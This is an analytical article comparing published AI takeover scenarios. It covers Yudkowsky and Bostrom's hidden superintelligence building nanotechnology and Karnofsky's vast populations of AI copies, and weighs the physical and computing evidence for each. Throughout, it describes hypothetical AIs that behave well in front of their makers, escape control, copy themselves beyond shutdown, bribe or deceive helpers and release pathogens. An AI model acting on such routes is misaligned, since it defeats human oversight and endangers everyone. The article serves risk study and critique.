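# How AI takeover stories say humanity would lose

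## What a takeover story has to explain

An AI takeover is a hypothetical scenario in which AI systems gain control of the world's future against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers have published many accounts of how it might happen, some as stories with dates and characters, others as arguments. Most start with a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, and most end in human defeat, but they disagree about what happens in between.

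A takeover story has to explain how humanity could lose to an AI, because an AI is a program that runs on a company's chips, in a locked building, on electricity bought from someone else. At the start of most of the stories, an engineer could still shut it down. People therefore often respond to warnings of extinction by asking "But how?", and Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote a set of short scenarios to answer that question in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned in September 2026 that AI could destroy humanity, Axios asked much the same question in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Axios also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. According to the article, they would first have to get much better at planning over long periods,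 hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

The stories concern AI more capable than today's. Some require only human-level AI, which can do roughly any work a person can do remotely from a computer. Others require superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Many copies of either kind can run at once if there are enough chips. A copy is one running instance of a model. Whether such an AI would want to take over is a separate dispute. Most of the stories assume it would, and a comparison of their methods can do the same.

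### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

In public argument, "doom" often covers several outcomes. Axios notes that some people mean extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Extinction simply means that no human being is left alive. Disempowerment means that people permanently lose the ability to decide what happens to them. Bales (2024), as summarised in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in settling humanity's future.

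Takeover, disempowerment and extinction can occur separately. In one scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, two AI systems win a world war and govern the survivors, whose lives they keep pleasant and entertaining. This is takeover and disempowerment without extinction, at least until the AIs no longer need people to run the economy and begin harvesting them as raw material. In another, almost everyone dies, though no AI takes over or seeks control. States write "red lines" into the software of their drone fleets. Crossing one line triggers a counterattack that crosses a more serious one, and the machines keep fighting as the populations behind them die out.

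Disempowerment without takeover is harder to picture. Governments might grant AIs legal rights, and the AIs might then earn most of the world's wealth and political influence through honest trade, with human consent at every step. People might live well but be permanently unable to reverse the result. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt excludes such cases from his definition of takeover, which requires AIs to seize effectively all power and does not count power they get through deals with humans if they largely keep their side.

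Greenblatt also guesses at the death toll. If AIs took over, he expects about half of the people then living to die, and he puts the chance of literal extinction at around 25%. His main reason for not going higher is that sparing humanity would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually command, so even a very slight wish to spare it might be enough. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because people would fight back rather than let an expanding machine industry kill them. Both are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, but neither writer assumes that a takeover would kill everyone.

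The difference matters for judging a method, because killing everyone is much harder than defeating them. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, worked through the arithmetic with two colleagues. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he wrote that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But those 800,000 might be unable to contest an AI's control. "Human defeat" in what follows therefore covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) treats permanent disempowerment and the claim that it amounts to an existential catastrophe as separate premises.

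### Four tasks for an endgame

Every story has a stretch in which the AI goes from having influence to being beyond human resistance. The means by which it does so is the story's endgame mechanism. Depending on the story, that mechanism may have to accomplish up to four things:

- Keep running where people cannot stop it. The AI can copy itself to machines its owners do not control, conceal what it is doing, or become so useful that nobody dares to pull the plug.
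- Gain physical means. Software needs robots, drones or laboratories to act on the world, or else people who will follow its instructions.
- Defeat or forestall resistance. Armies and governments will presumably object once they understand what is going on, so the AI has to overpower them, divide them, or see to it that they understand too late.
- Manage without human labour. An AI that kills the electricians goes down with the grid, unless it has self-sufficient infrastructure: power, chips, factories and repair that keep running with no people at work in them.

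This list is for comparing very different stories, and no published classification uses it. A story may leave out a task for good reason. For example, an AI that rules people and keeps them working can put off solving the problem of labour for a long time.

The closest published list to the one here is Vermeer's in Scientific American, which gives four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating without human support once society began to collapse. His team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. But they considered only extinction, and an AI seeking control could stop well short of that. A comparison that assumes the motive also doesn't need an entry for the objective, but it should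 list resistance separately because many of the stories depend on it.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, says an AI has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its lead is large enough to achieve complete world domination. At that point resistance is hopeless, but the term doesn't explain how the AI got there. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) treats gaining that advantage and using it to cause a catastrophe as separate steps.

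Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of a war that ends in rule by two AIs shows how the tasks apply to a full story. A social-media AI that wants to survive sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of another company, who copies out the code of a more general AI. The general AI takes over the internet on request, so neither AI can be switched off, and it gains many of the world's robots as well. Human resistance is harder to overcome. A minority of humanity, more than a few per cent but less than half, sides with the AIs and wins a world war. After the war, the AIs build, in private, a robot economy that can run without people. The story covers every task but explains some far more fully than others. The world war takes up three sentences, and the only explanation for the victory is that the winners had the AIs' help.

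### How earlier writers sorted the stories

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven scenarios then in circulation and finds that three variables are enough to tell them apart. The first is speed, meaning whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or grow by increments. The second is whether a single AI takes over or many do. The third is alignment, which covers both what goals the systems have and how they acquired them. A system may pursue exactly the poor target its developers trained it on, such as maximum production, or training may leave it with an unrelated goal, such as avoiding shutdown.

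They did list when and how a takeover becomes irreversible as another variable, which comes close to asking how the AI wins, but their answers give little detail. In the "brain-in-a-box" scenario, a single AI rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's, and its takeover is irreversible once it has been through an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement. This identifies when humanity loses without explaining how the AI defeats it.

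In a follow-up post later that month, which he and Clarke announced in *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?* (2021), Martin compared the same scenarios by the human decisions they depend on, the competitive pressure to keep deploying AI, how far developers can patch misbehaviour as it appears, and how capable the AI has to be. The required capability varies widely. A brain in a box must be able to beat the whole world from almost nothing. An AI that already runs factories and drones needs much less capability, and one that people hand power to bit by bit needs no ability to seize it. Slow stories require less capability, but they have to explain why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years, in some versions through a series of visible accidents.

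Martin could not settle how big a lead would be enough. Economic reasoning suggests that a challenger taking on everyone else would need a substantial share of the world's resources before it moved. History suggests that a smaller share could be enough, since Hitler controlled a microscopic share in 1920 and a significant one twenty years later. Martin also named nanotechnology, drones and robotics, biotechnology, persuasion, and hacking as possible means. He conceded that asking how capable an AI must be obscures the question of which capabilities it needs.

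Critch and Tsimerman classify cases of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, by who intended it, if anyone did. The first class is unintentional, as when machines that dominate the economy pave over farmland because solar panels are more profitable. The other four cover killing intended by a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or an AI. Every omnicide fits at least one of these five classes, and they assign each case to the first that fits. The same weapon can appear in any class. In their institutional scenario, a robotics company at war with governments releases lethal pathogens by drone and keeps the vaccine for its own staff. If an AI did this instead, the case would change class, but the biology would be the same. The taxonomy doesn't cover takeovers that leave people alive.

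Recent work on "loss of control", the usual term in policy, classifies it in other ways. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades cases by severity and permanence, from deviation to bounded loss of control to strict loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the International AI Safety Report's distinction between passive loss of control, where people delegate decisions until they can no longer oversee them, and active loss of control, where AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses seven dimensions, including intent, competency and whether one agent or several are involved.

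None of these schemes sorts stories by how the AI wins, since they serve other purposes. Someone who wants to prevent an omnicide needs to know whom to restrain, and someone planning a response needs to know how bad and how lasting the damage would be. But judging whether a story could come true requires evidence, and most of the evidence concerns particular methods of attack. For example, what biologists know about pathogens applies to every story that uses one, whether the AI is fast or slow, single or multiple.

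### Seven accounts and one question

Seven accounts, each built around a different mechanism, cover most of the ways these stories say humanity would lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom described a hidden superintelligence that builds nanotechnology, the classic case of victory through a single superior technology. Holden Karnofsky's argument relies on very large numbers of human-level AIs instead of a superintelligence, so it can be used to test whether they would be enough. In Gwern Branwen's story, an AI called Clippy wins by hacking into computer networks and taking them over. In the Sable story, from the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the AI relies on disease and hired workers, which makes the story a good test of how a program without a body gets things done. In *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AI gains political trust and a robot economy before it uses a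 bioweapon, so people hand over much of what it needs. In a scenario of rival AIs from the AI Futures Project, governments become the AI's allies. Paul Christiano, Critch, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe humans losing control through the economy, and their accounts count as one case because they may not need a decisive blow.

In any takeover story, a mechanism is necessary if humans would not lose without it. One can test this by removing the mechanism, keeping the rest of the story fixed, including the AI's abilities and the position it has already reached, and checking whether something else in the story could have the same effect.

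In the story of the two ruling AIs, the bribe is probably not necessary, since an AI that can hire robots and write code has other ways to get a rival's software. Whether the AIs needed their human allies is harder to judge. They have many robots, but the scenario gives no reason to think that robots alone would have won the war. The robot economy is necessary for humanity's extinction but not for its defeat. Without it, the AIs would still rule, but the survivors would still be alive because somebody would have to keep the power stations running.

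Some writers hold that a superintelligence would win by a method nobody can name in advance. If they are right, the test would settle less. How much it settles also depends on how the mechanism fails. If an AI foresees that a plan will not work, it can drop the plan and lose only time, but if it tries the plan and fails in public, it may reveal what it is while people can still cut the power to its chips.

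## Nanotechnology built by a hidden superintelligence: Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way to manufacture things with machines the size of large molecules that would place atoms exactly where a design calls for them. Nobody has built such a system. In the best-known takeover story, a superintelligence secretly designs one, gets unwitting people to make the first parts, and then kills everyone at almost the same time.

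Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI as a threat to human survival, told this story in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Bostrom retold it in *Cognitive Superpowers*, the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky gave a shorter and deadlier version in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of arguments on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

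### From a sudden jump to a beaker of proteins

Both writers start with a single AI that pulls far ahead before anyone reacts, the "brain in a box" scenario in Clarke and Martin's comparison. Yudkowsky explains how this might happen by comparing it to the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's physicists steadily added material to the reactor until each neutron gave rise, on average, to slightly more than one other. If that average is k, then n generations multiply the number of neutrons by kⁿ. Fermi ran the reactor at k = 1.0006. A generation took about a tenth of a second, so the reaction went through 1,200 generations in two minutes and doubled (1.0006¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 2). At k = 0.9994, it would have halved in the same time. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI working on its own design could cross a similar threshold. Progress would die out if each improvement led to slightly less than one further improvement,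 but would keep growing on its own if each led to slightly more.

Yudkowsky has other reasons for expecting a jump. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans went from caves to skyscrapers, and an AI that showed promise might suddenly receive a thousand times more hardware. These arguments make it plausible that steady work could end in a sudden leap, but they do not establish that AI research has such a threshold. Yudkowsky says he has no precise calculation, only his current opinion.

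He also expects the AI to think fast. He argues that physics permits a brain that computes a million times faster than a human one, and such a mind would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. Until it had tools of its own, though, it would have to wait for human hands to do anything. He compares its position to that of a human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only with mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. Its people would put all their ingenuity into getting faster arms. For the AI, molecular machines could be those faster arms. In 1992 the engineer K. Eric Drexler analysed molecular manipulators that would carry out more than a million operations a second.

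In Yudkowsky's route to these machines, the AI first learns to design proteins that do a chosen job. It emails the designs to commercial laboratories that make such molecules to order, and finds someone online it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the deliveries. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that accepts outside instructions and builds a better machine, which builds a better one still. Yudkowsky estimates that all this would take about a week once the AI can design the proteins. By his figure, that week would last 19,500 years for a mind running a million times faster than ours. He says this is just one path he happened to think of, and that he isn't smart enough to know whether there is a better one.

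Bostrom fits the plan into a longer sequence, which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, divides into four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. In the second, it takes over most of that work, and its intelligence explodes. In the third, covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan, behaves well in front of its makers and escapes their control if necessary. In the fourth, overt implementation, it already has what it needs and acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people so that nobody can interfere.

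Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take over: intelligence amplification (making itself smarter), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI has one of these superpowers only if it is substantially better at that task than the rest of civilisation combined, so no two agents can have the same one at once. He finds that only two of Yudkowsky's steps need a superpower, designing the molecules and getting from crude machines to advanced ones. Persuading someone to help doesn't need one, because gullible people follow strangers' instructions online every day, and neither does making the plan, since a human came up with it. An AI without internet access would first have to talk or hack its way out.

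In the 2022 version, the final product is "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines made of diamond-like material. They reproduce using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air, spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer. Yudkowsky writes that losing to such an AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. His 2008 chapter had a vaguer ending, in which the AI rearranges the matter of the solar system to suit its goals and people die because they are made of usable atoms. Bostrom allows for a version without an attack, in which an AI sure that nobody could stop it might cover the Earth with solar panels, reactors and computing centres within days or weeks, and people would die because they had nowhere left to live.

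### Weapons, factories and labour in one step

Nanotechnology explains how the AI gets weapons and factories and who does the work after the takeover. Most takeover stories need a separate explanation for each. Machines that can build anything, including copies of themselves, can serve as both weapons and industry, and no human has to keep them running.

In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky uses "rapid infrastructure" to mean the ability to act on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. Molecular machines would provide it because their basic movements are fast and because atoms are precise, ready-made parts available everywhere. Machines that copied themselves could also multiply quickly. If a machine with the mass of a bacterium, roughly a trillionth of a gram, copied itself once an hour and never ran short of energy or raw material, its descendants would weigh about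 a tonne after 60 doublings, or two and a half days. Yudkowsky writes that an AI with such machines would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure.

Nanotechnology also explains how the AI stays hidden. The only people involved are laboratory staff filling an ordinary order and one person with a beaker, and none of them knows what the molecules are for. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", and he thinks one helper would probably be enough to complete the covert phase.

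Nanotechnology also helps explain why the story needs only one AI. Martin could not settle how big a lead an AI would need over its rivals. In Yudkowsky's example, one AI solves the protein problem three days before another and reaches nanotechnology six hours before it. Those six hours are enough for it to shut down the other's research, though they would hardly matter if its tools were slower.

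The story works only if the nanotechnology is physically possible and an AI could design it with very few experiments. The evidence on these two claims is quite different, though people often argue about them as if they were a single issue.

### Are the machines physically possible?

Drexler popularised the idea of molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992), the source of the figure for manipulator speed. He imagined factories in which tiny rigid arms press reactive molecules together so that they bond exactly where the designer wants. These factories would mostly make stiff, diamond-like materials, and could make parts for more factories.

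In 2001 Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules, attacked the idea in Scientific American. He argued that controlling a chemical reaction requires controlling all the atoms around the reaction site, where there is no room for that many manipulators. He called this the problem of fat fingers. He said the fingers would also be sticky, because an atom bonded to a manipulator would not always detach when it should.

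Drexler replied that he had never proposed gripping atoms with fingers. He pointed to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that links amino acids into proteins by following genetic instructions, as proof that molecular machines can assemble things precisely. The two men debated the question in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he said that such molecules work in water and that he did not see how they could make the hard materials Drexler wanted. Drexler answered that his factories would use neither enzymes nor water. Smalley rejected that answer in a closing reply, and neither man changed his mind. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the proposal in 2006 and found that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would be.

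Molecular machines that copy themselves and live largely on air and light already exist. Some bacteria take their energy from sunlight and their carbon and nitrogen from the air, which is most of what diamondoid bacteria would have to do. But these natural bacteria also need liquid water and minerals, they grow only as fast as light and nutrients allow, and none of them is made of diamond or can follow instructions from a computer. An AI might use proteins and cells instead of diamond, but its weapon would then be much closer to an engineered disease, and it would lose the all-purpose factory in the original plan.

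*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 critique by the blogger titotal, concerns the diamond version. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" appears to be Yudkowsky's own, though the ideas behind it come from Drexler and from Robert Freitas, who wrote about medical nanorobots. Titotal asked Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, about the experimental work. Moriarty has worked on mechanosynthesis, which means building structures by mechanically pushing atoms and molecules into place. Experimenters have moved single atoms on surfaces this way, slowly and in carefully controlled conditions. Nobody has reported building a working machine part out of diamond, let alone a machine that builds others. Titotal concludes that the nanobots are much closer to a dead end than to a deadly threat.

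The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that something is impossible, particularly in a field where few people have worked. Some form of self-copying molecular machine is certainly possible, and Drexler's form may be too. But the shortage of experiments matters much more to the question of how an AI could design such a machine, because the AI would have so few results to learn from.

### Could an AI design them with few experiments?

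The week in Yudkowsky's story leaves almost no time for mistakes. He mentions laboratories that boasted of a 72-hour turnaround. At that rate, an AI could place two successive orders in a week. If it needed a hundred rounds, each depending on the results of the last, the work would take 300 days, and thinking a million times faster would not shorten the wait for deliveries. It could learn more from each round by ordering many variants at once, but then it would need more money and more helpers, and someone would be more likely to ask what the orders were for.

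In 2008 the first step looked like the hard one. Yudkowsky recalls in the MIRI list that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve the protein-folding problem without planet-sized computers, and he says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2. That program, from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins in 2020 about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. The critics were wrong about what the problem required. But AlphaFold 2 was trained on roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. No comparable collection exists for diamond-like machines, because nobody has made any. Predicting the shape of a protein is also a different task from inventing one that does a new job.

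Protein design has also improved. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues described in Nature a program called BindCraft, which designs proteins to stick to a chosen target. Between 10% and 100% of the designs they tested stuck, depending on the target. With earlier methods, researchers often had to screen thousands of candidates. The same year, a team from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported in Science that it had used repeated rounds of computing and testing to design enzymes from scratch for a reaction that takes several steps. This is harder than designing a protein that sticks to a target.

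These results partly support Yudkowsky's side of the argument. But a binding protein only has to stick to something, and an enzyme speeds up one reaction, while the first machine in the story has to receive instructions and build other machines. It would presumably need many parts that work together. Suppose it has 50 parts, and each independently has a 90% chance of working first time. The chance that all 50 work is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If each part has a 99% chance, this rises to about 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a designer who usually succeeds with single proteins may still often fail with a machine, and how much a more reliable designer would gain.

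Those who think a superintelligence could be that reliable point out that engineers rarely have to predict everything. No one can calculate every swirl of water in a pipe, but the forces stay within limits, so a sturdy pipe holds. An AI could likewise choose stiff, simple molecular parts whose unpredictable details don't matter. Sceptics answer that people learned which designs tolerate unpredictable details by building things. Making a reliable transistor took a lot of experimenting, and finding out which molecules behave as intended, and how to put them together, would probably require making and testing them.

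The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a more general doubt in a review of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom reasons that a slight increase in brainpower gave humans enormous power over other animals, so a large increase beyond human level should have at least as great an effect. Davis objects that much larger increases in brain size before humans evolved had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to have the kind of advantage over people that people have over mice, but Davis suggests it might be more like the advantage elephants have over mice. The comparison is a little unfair if the AI can do science, which elephants cannot. Still, human science has always needed instruments and experiments, and Davis is right that nobody has shown how far intelligence can replace them.

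Yudkowsky himself thinks failed attempts would be expensive. In the MIRI list, he says developers could not train an AI by letting it fail to build nanotechnology a million times. An AI able to build it would therefore need abilities that reach far beyond its training, which he sees as a reason to worry that its good behaviour in training would not carry over. The expense also allows a less alarming conclusion, that AIs may remain unable to design these machines until long after they can do most other work, when the world could look very different.

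Even a working protein machine would be far from the technology Yudkowsky's story requires. Some analysts grade this kind of technology on four levels. Productive systems modelled on living cells are on the third, and fast, large-scale manufacturing with atomic precision is on the fourth. They see catastrophic risk only at the fourth level, which they expect to take much longer to reach. Yudkowsky's AI gets from a beaker of proteins to the equivalent of the fourth level within days, and he explains this step in one sentence about machines that build better machines. There is little evidence that this could happen in a week. Researchers have made real progress in protein design, but they have done so by testing what they design.

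### What is left without it

*Cognitive Superpowers* answers such objections by warning readers not to fixate on the details, which nobody can know in advance. Bostrom treats any concrete scenario as a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could achieve its goals, since it would probably think of a better plan. Yudkowsky likewise calls his scenario a lower bound. But a plan sets a lower bound only if it would work. If the molecular machines would take years of experiments, the story no longer shows that an AI could win in a week. The belief that it would find another fast method then has to rest on a general argument about intelligence.

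In 2025 two writers on an online forum debated what would happen if exotic nanotechnology did not exist. The first writer argued that a superintelligence could still earn or steal a fortune within days or weeks and break into nearly every computer system. It could then hire, bribe, threaten or trick people to get them to block rival AIs and release pandemics, and rebuild afterwards with robots. The second writer agreed that AI might eventually win but disagreed that it could win quickly, because chips and power stations depend on long supply chains that would collapse in the chaos the AI had caused. The electricity grid might fail within days. AIs would therefore have to automate much of the economy before they could do without people.

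The second writer conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild without the grid, though painfully and slowly. By then the two disagreed less about whether an AI could win than about how long it would take. The second writer thought the delay mattered a great deal, because copies of an AI that escaped from a company's servers could do little on their own in the meantime. That would give precautions inside the company a better chance of working.

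If nanotechnology is impossible or takes decades, an equally clever, still hidden AI can still quickly improve itself, make plans, move money and break into networks. But its physical projects can go only as fast as deliveries, building work and human employees allow. An AI that can wait may still win without nanotechnology, but the defeat Yudkowsky describes requires it, because one AI with one accomplice goes from a laboratory order to control of the planet in about a week.

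The delay matters less than the loss of secrecy. One person with a beaker attracts no attention, but an AI that needs workers, premises and equipment for a year has to deceive far more people for far longer, and any of them may talk. The AI may also lose its lead over other AIs, since a year gives rival developers time to catch up, and it has Bostrom's superpowers only while it outclasses everyone else combined. The "brain in a box" scenario is much more plausible if the AI has to stay ahead for only a few days.

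The AI would risk little by trying the plan anyway. If the proteins did nothing, the accomplice would not know who had ordered the mixture, and the AI could try something slower without having revealed itself.

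## Human-level AI in very large numbers: Karnofsky's argument

In Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's stories, the AI wins because it is far cleverer than anyone who might stop it. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs no cleverer than capable humans could also win if there were enough of them. He asked readers to imagine a population of highly skilled people on another planet, about as large as ours and growing fast, who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He argued that anyone who would worry about those people should also worry about an equally large population of AIs.

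By defeat he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

### From one trained model to a rival population

Karnofsky argues that training a human-level AI takes a vast amount of computation but running one copy takes comparatively little, so when training ends the developer's chips can run an enormous number of copies. The copies do well-paid work such as programming and trading and use the earnings to rent more chips, while some of them look for ways to fit more copies onto each chip. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

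He then supposes that the copies want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it. He leaves the question of why they would to later posts. Because the copies run on machines that people own, they need somewhere safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters". There they acquire enough weapons, robots or control over other people's computers to overpower everyone else.

By late 2026, AI had not clearly reached the human level that Karnofsky's argument assumes. That November, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, none met its standard for an employee.

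### How Karnofsky gets to 300 million

Karnofsky took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation it would take to build and run an AI that could transform the economy. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation on a computer. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds

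A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for one year. That many copies would equal 6% of a world working-age population of 5 billion. Karnofsky notes that 300 million is more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces.

Both inputs are guesses, and changing either one changes the answer. *Counting AGIs*, a later attempt to estimate the first population of human-level AIs, cites Joe Carlsmith's judgement that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is probably enough to match a human brain. That figure would cut the population to 30 million. But a copy can work 24 hours a day while a person works about eight, so 300 million copies might do the work of 900 million people.

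The 300 million years of work is a total, while the number of copies that could run at once depends on the speed of the chips, which can be worked out from how long training took. If training took a year, the same chips could run about 300 million copies at once. If it took 100 days, the chips must be 3.65 times as fast, so they could run about 1.2 billion copies at once but would use up the 10³⁰ FLOP in 100 days. A developer who kept only a tenth of the chips from the year-long training run could run about 30 million copies and would need ten years to reach the same total. In practice the chips would keep running after matching the training total, so the copies could keep working as long as somebody paid for the electricity. The number running at once matters most in a fight, but the total may matter more in a long research programme.

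Existing models also take far more computing power to train than to run. According to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, Meta trained its Llama 3 70B model on about 24,000 chips, and one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can produce about 2,000 tokens a second with such a model. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. If each copy produces 40 tokens a second, each chip can run 50 copies, and the training cluster can run about 1.2 million.

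The gap exists because a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, and each token of that text takes about as much computation, within a small factor, as a token the model later produces. One reader of Karnofsky's post derived a rule of thumb from this: a developer who uses as much computation to run a model as to train it can produce roughly as much text as the model was trained on. The number of AI copies therefore depends more on the amount of training data than on the size of the model. The reader expected fresh data to run short, in which case the number of copies would level off after a few years while the individual copies kept improving.

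### The sum with 2025 and 2026 figures

The largest training run whose size is known, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. At Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that is enough for 160,000 years of work, about 2,000 times less than his figure. But the computation used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, and at that pace it would reach 10³⁰ FLOP around 2030. That projection may be too fast. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the electricity available to a network of US data centres could support a run of between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which puts Karnofsky's 10³⁰ FLOP near the top of the range.

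One training run is a poor guide to how many copies a company could run, though, because the largest companies now have far more chips than a single run needs. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, bases its estimate on OpenAI's chips instead. It assumes OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, and that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. That gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number of messages users send, gives about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

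The number of workers this makes depends on how many tokens a day's work takes, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make 80 million workers. The second uses tests by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens per software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

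OpenAI has added chips since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used about half of its computing that year to run models. The world had more than 15 million by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The table converts each estimate into people working eight hours a day. Its last two rows assume that every chip does as much work as OpenAI's did in 2025, with a model that needs as much computing to run as GPT-5. The last row also assumes that the chips are used only to run the model.

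| Basis | Computing power | Eight-hour workers, for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumptions | 10³⁰ FLOP in total | 900 million |
| Grok 4's training run, same running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total | 480,000 |
| OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 7 million |
| The same, end of 2025 | about 870,000 H100-equivalents | 13 million |
| All the world's AI chips, early 2026 | 15 million H100-equivalents | 220 million |

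Milkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that an H100 can do about an hour of expert labour in half an hour, for tasks that models can already do. A chip running all day would then replace six people, and the world's chips would replace 90 million. This is less than half the figure in the table but well within its uncertainty. If Epoch AI's interval is scaled up in the same way, the world's chips could do the work of between 12 million and more than 9 billion people. Nobody can tell from these figures whether AIs would outnumber human workers.

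The trend is clearer. Total AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. At that rate, 220 million workers would become 5 billion in under three years, even if each one still needed as much computing power. All these figures count only work that AIs can do, and running a model on more chips may not enable it to do a task it currently fails at.

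*AI 2027* has far fewer copies, with about 300,000 running at roughly 60 times human speed late in the story. Multiplying the two gives the equivalent of 18 million copies working around the clock at human speed, or 54 million people working eight-hour days. But this total understates the advantage of speed on problems where each step depends on the one before. A fast copy can do 60 days of such thinking in one day, while 60 human-speed copies may still need most of the 60 days.

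### When each copy is expensive

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have led some readers to doubt that there would be so many copies. In 2025 one forum writer pointed out that OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 a task at its highest setting, and argued that Karnofsky's scenario would be much less plausible if the first human-level AIs were as expensive. Someone replied that running many copies in parallel is also a way of spending more computation on a problem, so the two scenarios differ less than they seem to. That may be true of the total work done, but there would still be fewer separate workers. *Counting AGIs* considers an AI that needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person to do the same work. At that rate, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would become 300,000.

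The cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to a September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. At that pace, a $3,000 task would cost $230 after one year and $18 after two, and a thousandfold cost disadvantage would disappear in a little under three years. High costs would therefore delay the population explosion but not prevent it. There would then be a period when people could study human-level AI while few copies of it existed, which Karnofsky's original version doesn't include.

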